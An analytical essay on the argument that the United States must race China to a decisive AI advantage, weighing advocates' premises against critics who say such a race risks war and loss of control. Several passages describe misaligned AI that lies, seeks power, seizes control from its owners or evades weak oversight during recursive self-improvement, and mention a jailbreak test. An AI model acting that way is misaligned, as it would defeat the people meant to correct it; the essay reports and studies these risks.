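# The argument that decisive AI power requires the United States to race China

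## What the argument claims and how it reached Washington

By 2025, many officials, technology executives and national-security writers in American debates about artificial intelligence (AI) held the race argument. They argued that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI would be able to dominate every other country. If that country were China, in their view, an authoritarian government would set the terms on which everyone else lived, perhaps permanently. They concluded that the United States had to build it first and should not hold its own developers back while China continued.

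Some of the people who build AI think that it could cause a catastrophe, and that haste makes one more likely. An advocate of racing can deny this danger, or accept it but argue that a Chinese victory would be worse or more likely, so speed still comes first. Both positions support racing today, but someone who denies the danger should change course once tests or accidents show it is real. Someone who considers a Chinese victory the greater threat can accept that evidence and keep racing until the danger from AI becomes the greater one.

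### The vocabulary of the debate

Adversary risk is the danger that a hostile state, here China, gains a decisive advantage through AI. Accident risk is the danger that AI causes a catastrophe nobody intended. It includes loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not choose and people can no longer correct or stop them. Alignment, which means making AI systems act as their designers and users intend, aims to prevent this. Loss of control does not require a malicious machine. Edmon Begoli, who directs an AI security centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, told The Washington Times (2024) that he feared a misaligned system "so good at doing what it does, it can hurt us", rather than "some big mind trying to kill humans". Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any danger of mass death or lasting harm to civilisation from AI, whether by accident, misuse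 or war.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches capable humans at nearly all mental work, while a superintelligence far exceeds them. Racing means putting speed first to reach a decisive capability before a rival does. Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or pausing AI development, by one country alone or by agreement. Pacing is a mild form of restraint that slows the growth of AI capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Any agreement would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying.

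Whether two rivals could agree on restraint depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other holds back. Joint restraint comes second, a joint race third, and holding back alone last. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up in a race that they like less than joint restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side ranks joint restraint first and racing alone second, so it races only if it expects the other to race. A government that fears only its rival will tend to be in a prisoner's dilemma. If it also thinks that a lone winner might lose control of its own AI, it has a reason to rank joint restraint first, as in a trust dilemma.

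### What would make an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, a researcher who wrote about the race argument for the think tank Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition as a lead, in technology and in other respects, "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) restates it as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents. Advocates of racing usually choose milder words. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats the milder phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. Their common idea is a decisive advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

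Bostrom worried less about China than about the AI system itself. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book, reconstructs his reasoning as follows. An AI system goes through an "intelligence explosion", a rapidly accelerating rise in its own intelligence. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, and it then determines the fate of humanity. In the race argument, the advantage belongs to the government that owns the system instead of to the system itself. This change is harmless only if the system does what the government wants. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced systems may be misaligned and seize power for themselves, in which case building them to gain a decisive advantage may be "a fundamentally flawed strategy". The central idea of the race argument therefore came from the literature on accident risk, and an advocate who uses it has to explain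 why the accident will not happen or why the risk is worth taking.

Advocates usually describe two routes to such an advantage, one of them military. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes novel weapons with transformative uses in attack and defence, along with cyberwarfare that might completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. The cyberwarfare matters a great deal because China has nuclear weapons, and a lead that left them usable would hardly amount to domination.

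The other route is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. According to Mateusz, the loop starts when AI can replace people as the main driver of AI research. Developers can then run many copies of the system at once, each thinking much faster than a human, and every improvement speeds up work on the next. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that, in that case, a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

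These routes are probably better understood as two stages of one process. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects a national project to automate AI development first, and then the development of whatever other technologies would make the advantage decisive. Recursive self-improvement creates the lead, and weapons or cyber tools turn it into power over a rival. Whether the advantage is decisive therefore depends on the size of the lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, focuses on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. A technology that spread gradually through economies, as in the Industrial Revolution, would not necessarily give the leading state such an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI might be decisive against today's systems but not against a rival only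 slightly behind.

### From an investor's essay to a full-page advertisement

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. For some years the worry was mostly about ordinary competition. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one danger of regulation was that it might slow American industry while "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

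A month later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) went much further in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk of AI". He argued that the Chinese Communist Party sees the technology as a tool for controlling populations and intends to spread it abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps. He proposed letting American companies build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and adopted Ronald Reagan's slogan "We win, they lose."

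Andreessen is one of the deniers, at least on loss of control. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He did accept that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm, and proposed countering this with existing law and defensive uses of AI. His case for racing also doesn't rely on Bostrom's concept. In the same essay he compared AI to air, said it would be everywhere, and opposed any regulatory barrier to open-source models. If AI is that easy to get, no country could keep a decisive lead in it for long. He feared the worldwide spread of a Chinese model of society, which is a serious concern but a different one from a sudden monopoly of power.

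The stronger claim, that whoever develops AGI first will dominate permanently, was by then spreading within the Biden administration. Transformer reports that key officials grew concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that policy circles took up this claim along with the ideas that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. According to Mateusz, the claim became prominent in public only in 2024, mainly through long essays by Aschenbrenner and Amodei.

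Altman put the argument more simply in The Washington Post on 25 July 2024. Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (2024) reports his claim that the world could have an AI led by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian one, and that "there is no third option". If authoritarian governments took the lead, Altman wrote, they would force companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he wanted from Washington better security for data centres and model files, far more physical infrastructure, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new global institutions, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman did not deny that AI carries risks, but he made a democratic victory the condition for keeping them small, so winning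 had to come first even if it was not more important. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also found an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

The argument became a formal proposal to Congress on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's ten key recommendations was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Congress created the Commission, a bipartisan body, in 2000 to advise it on the security side of economic relations with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies,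 and to fund those contracts. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part describes superintelligence rather than AGI, so it is hard to tell where the race is supposed to end. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. Commissioner Michael Kuiken applied this reasoning to AGI and concluded that the United States would face "a perpetual strategic disadvantage"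 if China got there first.

His colleague Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Tong reported the remark in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* without further support. Mateusz recounts the journalist Garrison Lovely's objection that the Commission had cited no evidence of a Chinese government plan to build AGI for decisive advantage. The Commission's own chapter found the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. The recommendation includes no mention of the danger of accidents and no safety condition for the programme, and it is unclear from the wording whether the commissioners thought the danger unreal or merely secondary.

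On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and the US military. In an accompanying letter, which Scale AI posted online, he wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and that China's government was spending about ten times as much as Washington on putting AI to use. He also asked for federal standards for testing AI systems, which suggests he thought they carried some risk. But he told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

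### The charge of corporate self-interest

Andreessen, Altman and Wang all stood to gain if Washington believed them. Wang, for example, whose company sells data, used his letter to urge the government to move its AI spending towards the private sector's pattern, with 30 per cent going to data. Critics go further and accuse AI companies of promoting the race story to escape regulation and win public money.

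Transformer has collected much of the evidence. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group that Meta funds ran advertisements about the race in 2025, while its chief executive attacked state AI laws on the same grounds. According to The New Yorker, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales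 pitch".

Andreessen has described how well the argument works. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reports Andreessen's account of two conversations with the same policymaker. The official wanted to damage the technology companies until China came up, and then wanted them to succeed.

This is good evidence that companies knew the race story was useful to them, but much weaker evidence that they don't believe it. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Grace Werner (2024) argues that the industry's shift from talking about benefiting humanity to talking about national rivalry served its commercial interests. But she also finds a deep conviction in Altman's and Amodei's early writings that AI is a winner-take-all game. Werner shares the belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals lead in it, but she still rejects the race.

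The companies' interests also differ. Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI developers need, wants to sell them abroad and calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic wants tighter controls. Each presents its preferred policy as the way for America to win. The critics also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risk. The foundation also funded some of the research centres that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race.

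A claim is not false just because the speaker stands to gain from it. Andreessen accused some supporters of AI regulation of seeking profit, but conceded that their arguments still deserved an answer on the merits. His own argument deserves the same treatment. Speakers' interests matter more when listeners have to take their word for something. Listeners had to take Altman's word for his story of a secret Chinese project, and an official had reason to discount it when it came with a request for billions. Helberg's statement that China is racing towards AGI needs similar caution, since he was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. But anyone can check the reasoning behind the claim that a first superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world.

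## The case for racing, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the argument is short. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject it, but they also identify the four assumptions behind it, and its advocates would probably accept the list:

1. Developers can build AGI, or some comparably powerful AI, soon.
2. Whoever controls such an AI while competitors do not gains a decisive advantage.
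3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another country, here China, is racing to build such an AI or is likely to.

Therefore, the United States should race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as a policy in which a government prioritizes avoiding rules and voluntary limits that slow its own frontier AI development, and trying to slow its competitors' development. The argument for racing appeals to national self-interest, so it doesn't require American dominance to be better for the world than Chinese dominance, though most advocates think it would be.

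The four premises don't quite establish the conclusion. They imply that losing would be terrible and that somebody else is trying to win, but they leave out any harm racing itself might do. The argument also needs the premise that racing adds less danger than it removes. Advocates who deny accident risk can easily accept that premise, but those who acknowledge the risk have to compare the two dangers.

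### Powerful AI is coming soon

Aschenbrenner (2024) made the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He had worked at OpenAI on the team studying how to control superhuman AI. According to Aalborg University, the company fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he then founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion. He forecasts progress by counting orders of magnitude, which Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, explains as tenfold increases in effective computing power. On this basis he expected AGI in about 2027.

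In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, although it could take considerably longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His evidence was a decade of steady improvement as developers added computing power and training. He also reported that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on the next system.

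The case for racing doesn't require certainty that transformative AI is near. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that even a 60 or 70 per cent chance of it arriving within about three years would have significant implications for grand strategy. Recent events have supported the premise of short timelines. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But if transformative AI is near, there is also less time to learn how to control it, which makes accident risk more pressing.

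### It would give its owner a decisive advantage

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* about China, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, and that they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of what a technological gap does in battle is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

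Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technology gap in the Gulf War. If research runs ten times faster than normal, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which was the size of that gap. At the same pace, a six-month lead equals only five years. His claim that months might be enough therefore depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, which he calls plausible.

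Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an enemy's arsenal before the enemy could use it. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would cross the border to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This is the weakest part of his case, because the weapons are conjectures and an attack meant to disarm a nuclear power fails if even a few missiles survive. His argument also depends on factories that can mass-produce newly designed weapons, and he admits that unknown frictions could slow things down.

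In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a less demanding version, an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" while offering a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. Amodei compares this with Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He calls the best result an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

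The initial lead could be temporary if the coalition turned it into a lasting one. Amodei is therefore relying on bargaining power more than on a disarming strike, but the bargain still depends on a military that adversaries cannot hope to match.

In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch make a case for competing that doesn't depend on a decisive moment. They distinguish definite races, in which the first to cross the finish line stays the winner, from indefinite races, which have no finish line. In an indefinite race, a competitor has to stay ahead all the time, but a loser can recover. They class AI as an indefinite race, like the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

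They still see two dangers in falling behind. If China built economically transformative AI first, its economy might outgrow America's, and they argue that economic size decided the Second World War. A pause might also let China catch up for a while. Xi Jinping could then believe he had only a short time in which to attack Taiwan, a "now or never" pressure that they call "temporal claustrophobia". But the same pressure could arise if America raced ahead, since a China that expected to fall far behind would also believe its time was running out.

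### Security depends on who holds it

In terms of self-interest, this premise is almost self-evident, because a government able to dominate all others, whatever its political system, would threaten every country outside its control. But advocates focus on what the Chinese government in particular would do with such power.

The best argument for racing is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, and those people can refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner describes a robotic army and police force that would obey a single leader perfectly, and AI systems that would assess every citizen for dissent. Anthropic also argues that reliance on human enforcers has historically limited authoritarian rule. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring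 of communications. Amodei finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that present decisions would determine whether democracies or authoritarian states built these systems.

Aschenbrenner says he wants democracies to win because he doesn't know what the right values are and trusts free societies to discover and correct their mistakes. He concedes that anyone with this much power would find it hard to resist using it, but he hopes the American constitutional tradition would hold. That is a lot to hope for, because perfectly obedient robots would remove the same check on a leader in Washington as on one in Beijing. Amodei also warns that the tools democracies need against autocracies could create tyranny at home.

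The premise applies equally to China. A Chinese official who believes that AI can give a country a decisive advantage has good reason to fear an American one. If both governments accept the second and third premises, each has a motive to race, and the fourth premise becomes much more likely to be true.

### China is racing, or will

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected China to make an extraordinary effort "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, though he didn't claim that China was already racing. He thought AI progress would soon become too dramatic for the Party to miss. He gave several reasons to think China could then compete. It could already make fairly advanced chips, which he judged only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. And because American labs had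 poor security, China could steal their algorithms or even a finished model.

If China can steal American models, every American advance speeds China up too, so racing has to include security. Aschenbrenner wants the government to lock down the labs urgently, and a policy that only removed restrictions on developers would fall well short of what he proposes.

J. Michael Waller, an analyst at the Center for Security Policy, puts the premise more strongly. In *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (Washington Examiner, 2025), he wrote that Xi "has been building a superweapon". This claim needs evidence about China's aims, whereas Aschenbrenner's conditional version can hold without proof that China has a crash programme today.

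This premise is behind the usual objection to stopping alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The reply pointed to plans by the Chinese technology company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, and warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

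The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, raised the same objection in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) adds that an American ban would leave the underlying risks in place. This is a good point against a country acting alone, since a Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans too, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that stops both countries.

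Aschenbrenner calls such an agreement "fanciful". He reasons that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that a delay of a few months could leave it behind permanently. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have changed little. With AI, a secret sprint might give one side a decisive lead. He therefore expects the temptation to cheat to destroy any treaty, at least around the time superintelligence first appears. In January 2026 Amodei argued that authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped, and that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a halt, though he moved towards pacing later that year.

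### Three more reasons for speed

People who want to race often add that sick and poor people would benefit sooner. Amodei imagines the economies of developing countries growing by 20 per cent a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. He calls this a dream scenario, but delaying even a small part of it would do serious harm. This argument does not depend on competition with China. It does assume that the AI works as intended, and a catastrophe large enough to end the benefits would be worse than getting them a year late.

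Another argument for racing is that it could help safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain on their opponents' behalf that findings about weak systems may not hold for stronger ones, so researchers need advanced systems to study. Those systems might also do much of the alignment research themselves. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation raised a related objection to the Future of Life Institute's proposal, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first.

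There is some evidence that AI can do this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattering users. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general ability.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that when work is hard to measure, automated researchers could produce a persuasive but catastrophically wrong safety assessment, even without trying to sabotage anything. Success on benchmarks doesn't answer this concern. And if researchers learn most from advanced systems, they need time to study each one before its successor arrives, and a race would shorten that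 time.

Advocates also argue that if someone is going to build superintelligence, it should be the more careful developer, and that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. Anthropic has collected the evidence for this claim. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), and the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese labs also often release their models for anyone to download, which lets users remove any safeguards.

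Those differences are large, even allowing for Anthropic's rivalry with the labs it criticises, but they mostly concern misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse a terrorist's request and still be unable to control a much more capable one. In *Superalignment*, his chapter on controlling advanced AI, Aschenbrenner complained that no lab had shown much willingness to sacrifice other goals for safety. An American developer might be safer than a Chinese one and still not be safe enough. Anthropic also expects a close race to push labs in both countries into releasing models without prudent testing, so even on its own account the American advantage in safety depends on a comfortable lead.

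### How Aschenbrenner would spend a lead

Most of these advocates openly acknowledge the risk of accidents. Amodei calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". Prasad and Welch make an exception to their case for competing if existential safety concerns become overwhelming. Waller says AI "can easily get out of control", but argues that the United States can no longer take the precautions that would be sensible in normal times. ITIF comes closer to denying the risk. Its *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) describes today's systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", although it also supports audits and incident monitoring.

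Aschenbrenner discusses the danger in the most detail and warns that "we're counting way too much on luck here." Developers align current models largely by having people rate the models' answers and reinforcing the good ones. He expects this method to fail once a system produces work that people cannot judge, such as a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A system that learns by trial and error to make money may learn to lie or seek power if those strategies succeed. In an intelligence explosion, failures might go from harmless to catastrophic in less than a year, with little chance for developers to learn in between.

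Aschenbrenner takes the risk of accidents seriously, but he calls himself an optimist and has argued publicly against a pause. He thinks misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dangers nobody has foreseen, and fears that superintelligence might let authoritarians rule for billions of years.

His solution is to build a large lead and use some of it for safety. The United States might delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. Developers would keep the most advanced systems on isolated computers, monitor them with other AI systems and avoid the riskiest training methods. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. America would promise to share the peaceful benefits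 of superintelligence and not to interfere in Chinese affairs, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

The plan depends heavily on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner thinks two years would be enough to manage the dangers. If the lead is only two months, he expects the United States to race "no holds barred" through its own intelligence explosion, and says even a narrow win would probably be a pyrrhic victory. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the lead at the time was close to six months, a six-month safety delay would have used up all of it.

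Aschenbrenner also gives no rule for deciding when to slow down. He predicts ambiguous warning signs, reassuring test results and systems that nobody fully understands. Officials who had raced because they feared China would then have to lose time for a safety gain they couldn't be sure of. He knows this is difficult, and says leaders should take building each new generation of superintelligence as seriously as launching a military operation. But his argument for racing gives them much clearer reasons to continue than to stop.

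### The premise that carries the most weight

The most important premise is that AI would give its owner a decisive advantage. The argument still works if the other premises are weakened somewhat. If powerful AI is 15 years away, the United States can start racing later. If China isn't racing now, Aschenbrenner can reply that it will start when it sees what is at stake. But without a decisive advantage, losing the race wouldn't be permanent, and a few months of cheating wouldn't be enough to make a treaty worthless.

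Aschenbrenner contrasts superintelligence with hypersonic missiles and stealth. The United States would like to lead in those technologies, he writes, but it can fall behind in one or two and make up the difference elsewhere. If AI conferred no decisive advantage, it would belong in the same category. In that case, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call the contest a race, because no achievement would count as winning it, and the countries behind might catch up or jointly resist the leader. Prasad and Welch, and Anthropic in its 2026 paper, already describe a contest without a finish line, so they have a weaker reason than Aschenbrenner to accept extra danger in exchange for speed.

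A model by Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the premise matters. Two states each choose either to pause or to race, and a winner that has raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. W measures the winner's advantage, from 0, where a safe loser does as well as a safe winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The following results from the model assume that the states are evenly matched and that uncertainty about the technology is low (0.1 in the model). When W is 1, a joint pause is worth keeping only if the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. When W is 0.3, any harm at all is enough. Pausing while the rival races is harder to justify, but the same drop in W still lowers the threshold from about 9 times the value of a safe win to about 2.

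If AI would not give a state decisive power, some of the accident risk would disappear too, because an AI that could not help a state overpower its rivals would be less likely to overpower humanity by itself. But a much weaker system could still help someone create a pandemic, so advocates of racing would be risking mass death to avoid a setback from which the country could recover. Deterring an attack on Taiwan would remain a good reason to stay ahead, and could justify export controls, better security at the labs and heavy investment. It seems unlikely to justify refusing a six-month delay that developers needed to make a dangerous system safe.

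## The case that a race for decisive power defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises of the case for racing are reasons not to race. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let the first state to build it defeat any other. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a race exposes the United States to war with China and to losing control of its own AI. Even if the country avoided both and won, they add, its democracy might not survive.

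### A rival with reason to attack first

Nuclear weapons let a weaker country deter a stronger one by threatening more damage than victory would be worth. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. A superintelligence able to find and destroy China's missiles, as Aschenbrenner imagines, would remove that protection. China's leaders would then have to act before the system was finished, because afterwards they could no longer threaten nuclear retaliation.

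Rivals could start by attacking data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles rather than nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would limit its response. Katzke and Futerman think these milder options may make an attack more likely, since an attacker who expects limited retaliation has less to fear. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to military force. A war game's outcome depends on its rules and players, so this is only modest evidence.

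American advocates have given Beijing reasons to worry. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" refers to the year the Soviet Union, also ruled by a communist party, collapsed. Beijing may not be much reassured that private companies are doing the work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

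Advocates of racing can reply that China would not dare attack the American programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concede that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not stop the programme, and that it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States ran that risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think another government might do so if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories.

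The reply that Chinese leaders don't take superintelligence seriously also weakens the race argument. If they don't believe AI could be decisive, they have little reason to race for it, and the United States has less reason to hurry.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND Corporation study, partly supports the sceptics. It examined three scenarios for preventive attack and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If so, much of the danger would come after an American victory. Aschenbrenner expects the winner to offer China a deal at that point, but the winner would also be tempted to destroy China's programme before it caught up.

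A war could also begin without either government planning to attack the other's AI. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they cannot reliably measure AI capability, and Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could each expect to win the same war. One might not know, for example, that the other had already broken into its military networks. A state that thought it was falling behind might automate part of its nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a race also raises the stakes of the dispute over Taiwan, which could already cause a war.

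#### Secrecy, a close race and promises

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, which would remove the motive for racing. The United States might hide its progress. Or the race might be so close that China would rather try to win it.

They think concealment is unlikely to work, because a project on this scale needs vast amounts of electricity, construction, chips and researchers. Soviet spies penetrated even the original Manhattan Project. But Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes the reasonable point that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise. He adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will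 lead to superintelligence.

Partial secrecy seems the most plausible outcome, and it might be worse than no secrecy. A rival can see a data centre and its power lines but not how capable the model inside is, so the rival would have to guess how much time it had left.

If the tight security that Aschenbrenner wants stopped Chinese spies from stealing American models, China's remaining option would be force. Concentrating the work in a few heavily guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy.

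A close race might keep the peace, because each side would still hope to win, but neither would have any time to spare for safety. The most serious difficulty for Aschenbrenner is that he relies on a comfortable American lead to make superintelligence safe, yet if both sides believe that AI is decisive, that lead also gives China its strongest reason to attack.

The United States could try to reassure China by promising not to use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, but Patell and Guest explain why such a promise is hard to believe. A government that broke its word would normally lose reputation or trade, but those losses might look trivial to one that could dominate everybody. Its intentions might also change once domination became possible, and a government that already planned to dominate China would make the same promise and wait.

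They are more hopeful about a realistic case in which China is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to one, and whether the United States would use it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to keep China from attacking. That seems right, but reassurance works only to the extent that China doubts what advocates of racing say about AI.

### Why a decisive advantage needs a sudden leap

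*The Manhattan Trap* connects the size of the prize to the danger of losing control of it. The argument goes as follows.

To be decisive, a superintelligence would have to be able to beat every military, every other advanced AI and every plausible alliance of them that existed when it was ready. One that could defeat the armed forces of 2026 would not be decisive if China's forces had improved nearly as much by then.

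If AI improves gradually, decisive power is hard to achieve. A country slightly behind the leader reaches each level of capability soon afterwards, and new methods spread across borders. The leader might still pull away over many years, but its rivals would see defeat coming and could steal the technology or attack while they still had the means.

A decisive advantage therefore requires AI to advance beyond what rivals can match before they can copy it, catch up or intervene. The most likely cause of such a rapid advance is recursive self-improvement.

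Developers are also least likely to stay in control during such a leap because, as Aschenbrenner himself accepts, their methods may stop working when they have little time to find new ones. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors during the leap, with very little human oversight. A failure would also do the most damage at this point, because a machine that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat those of its owner.

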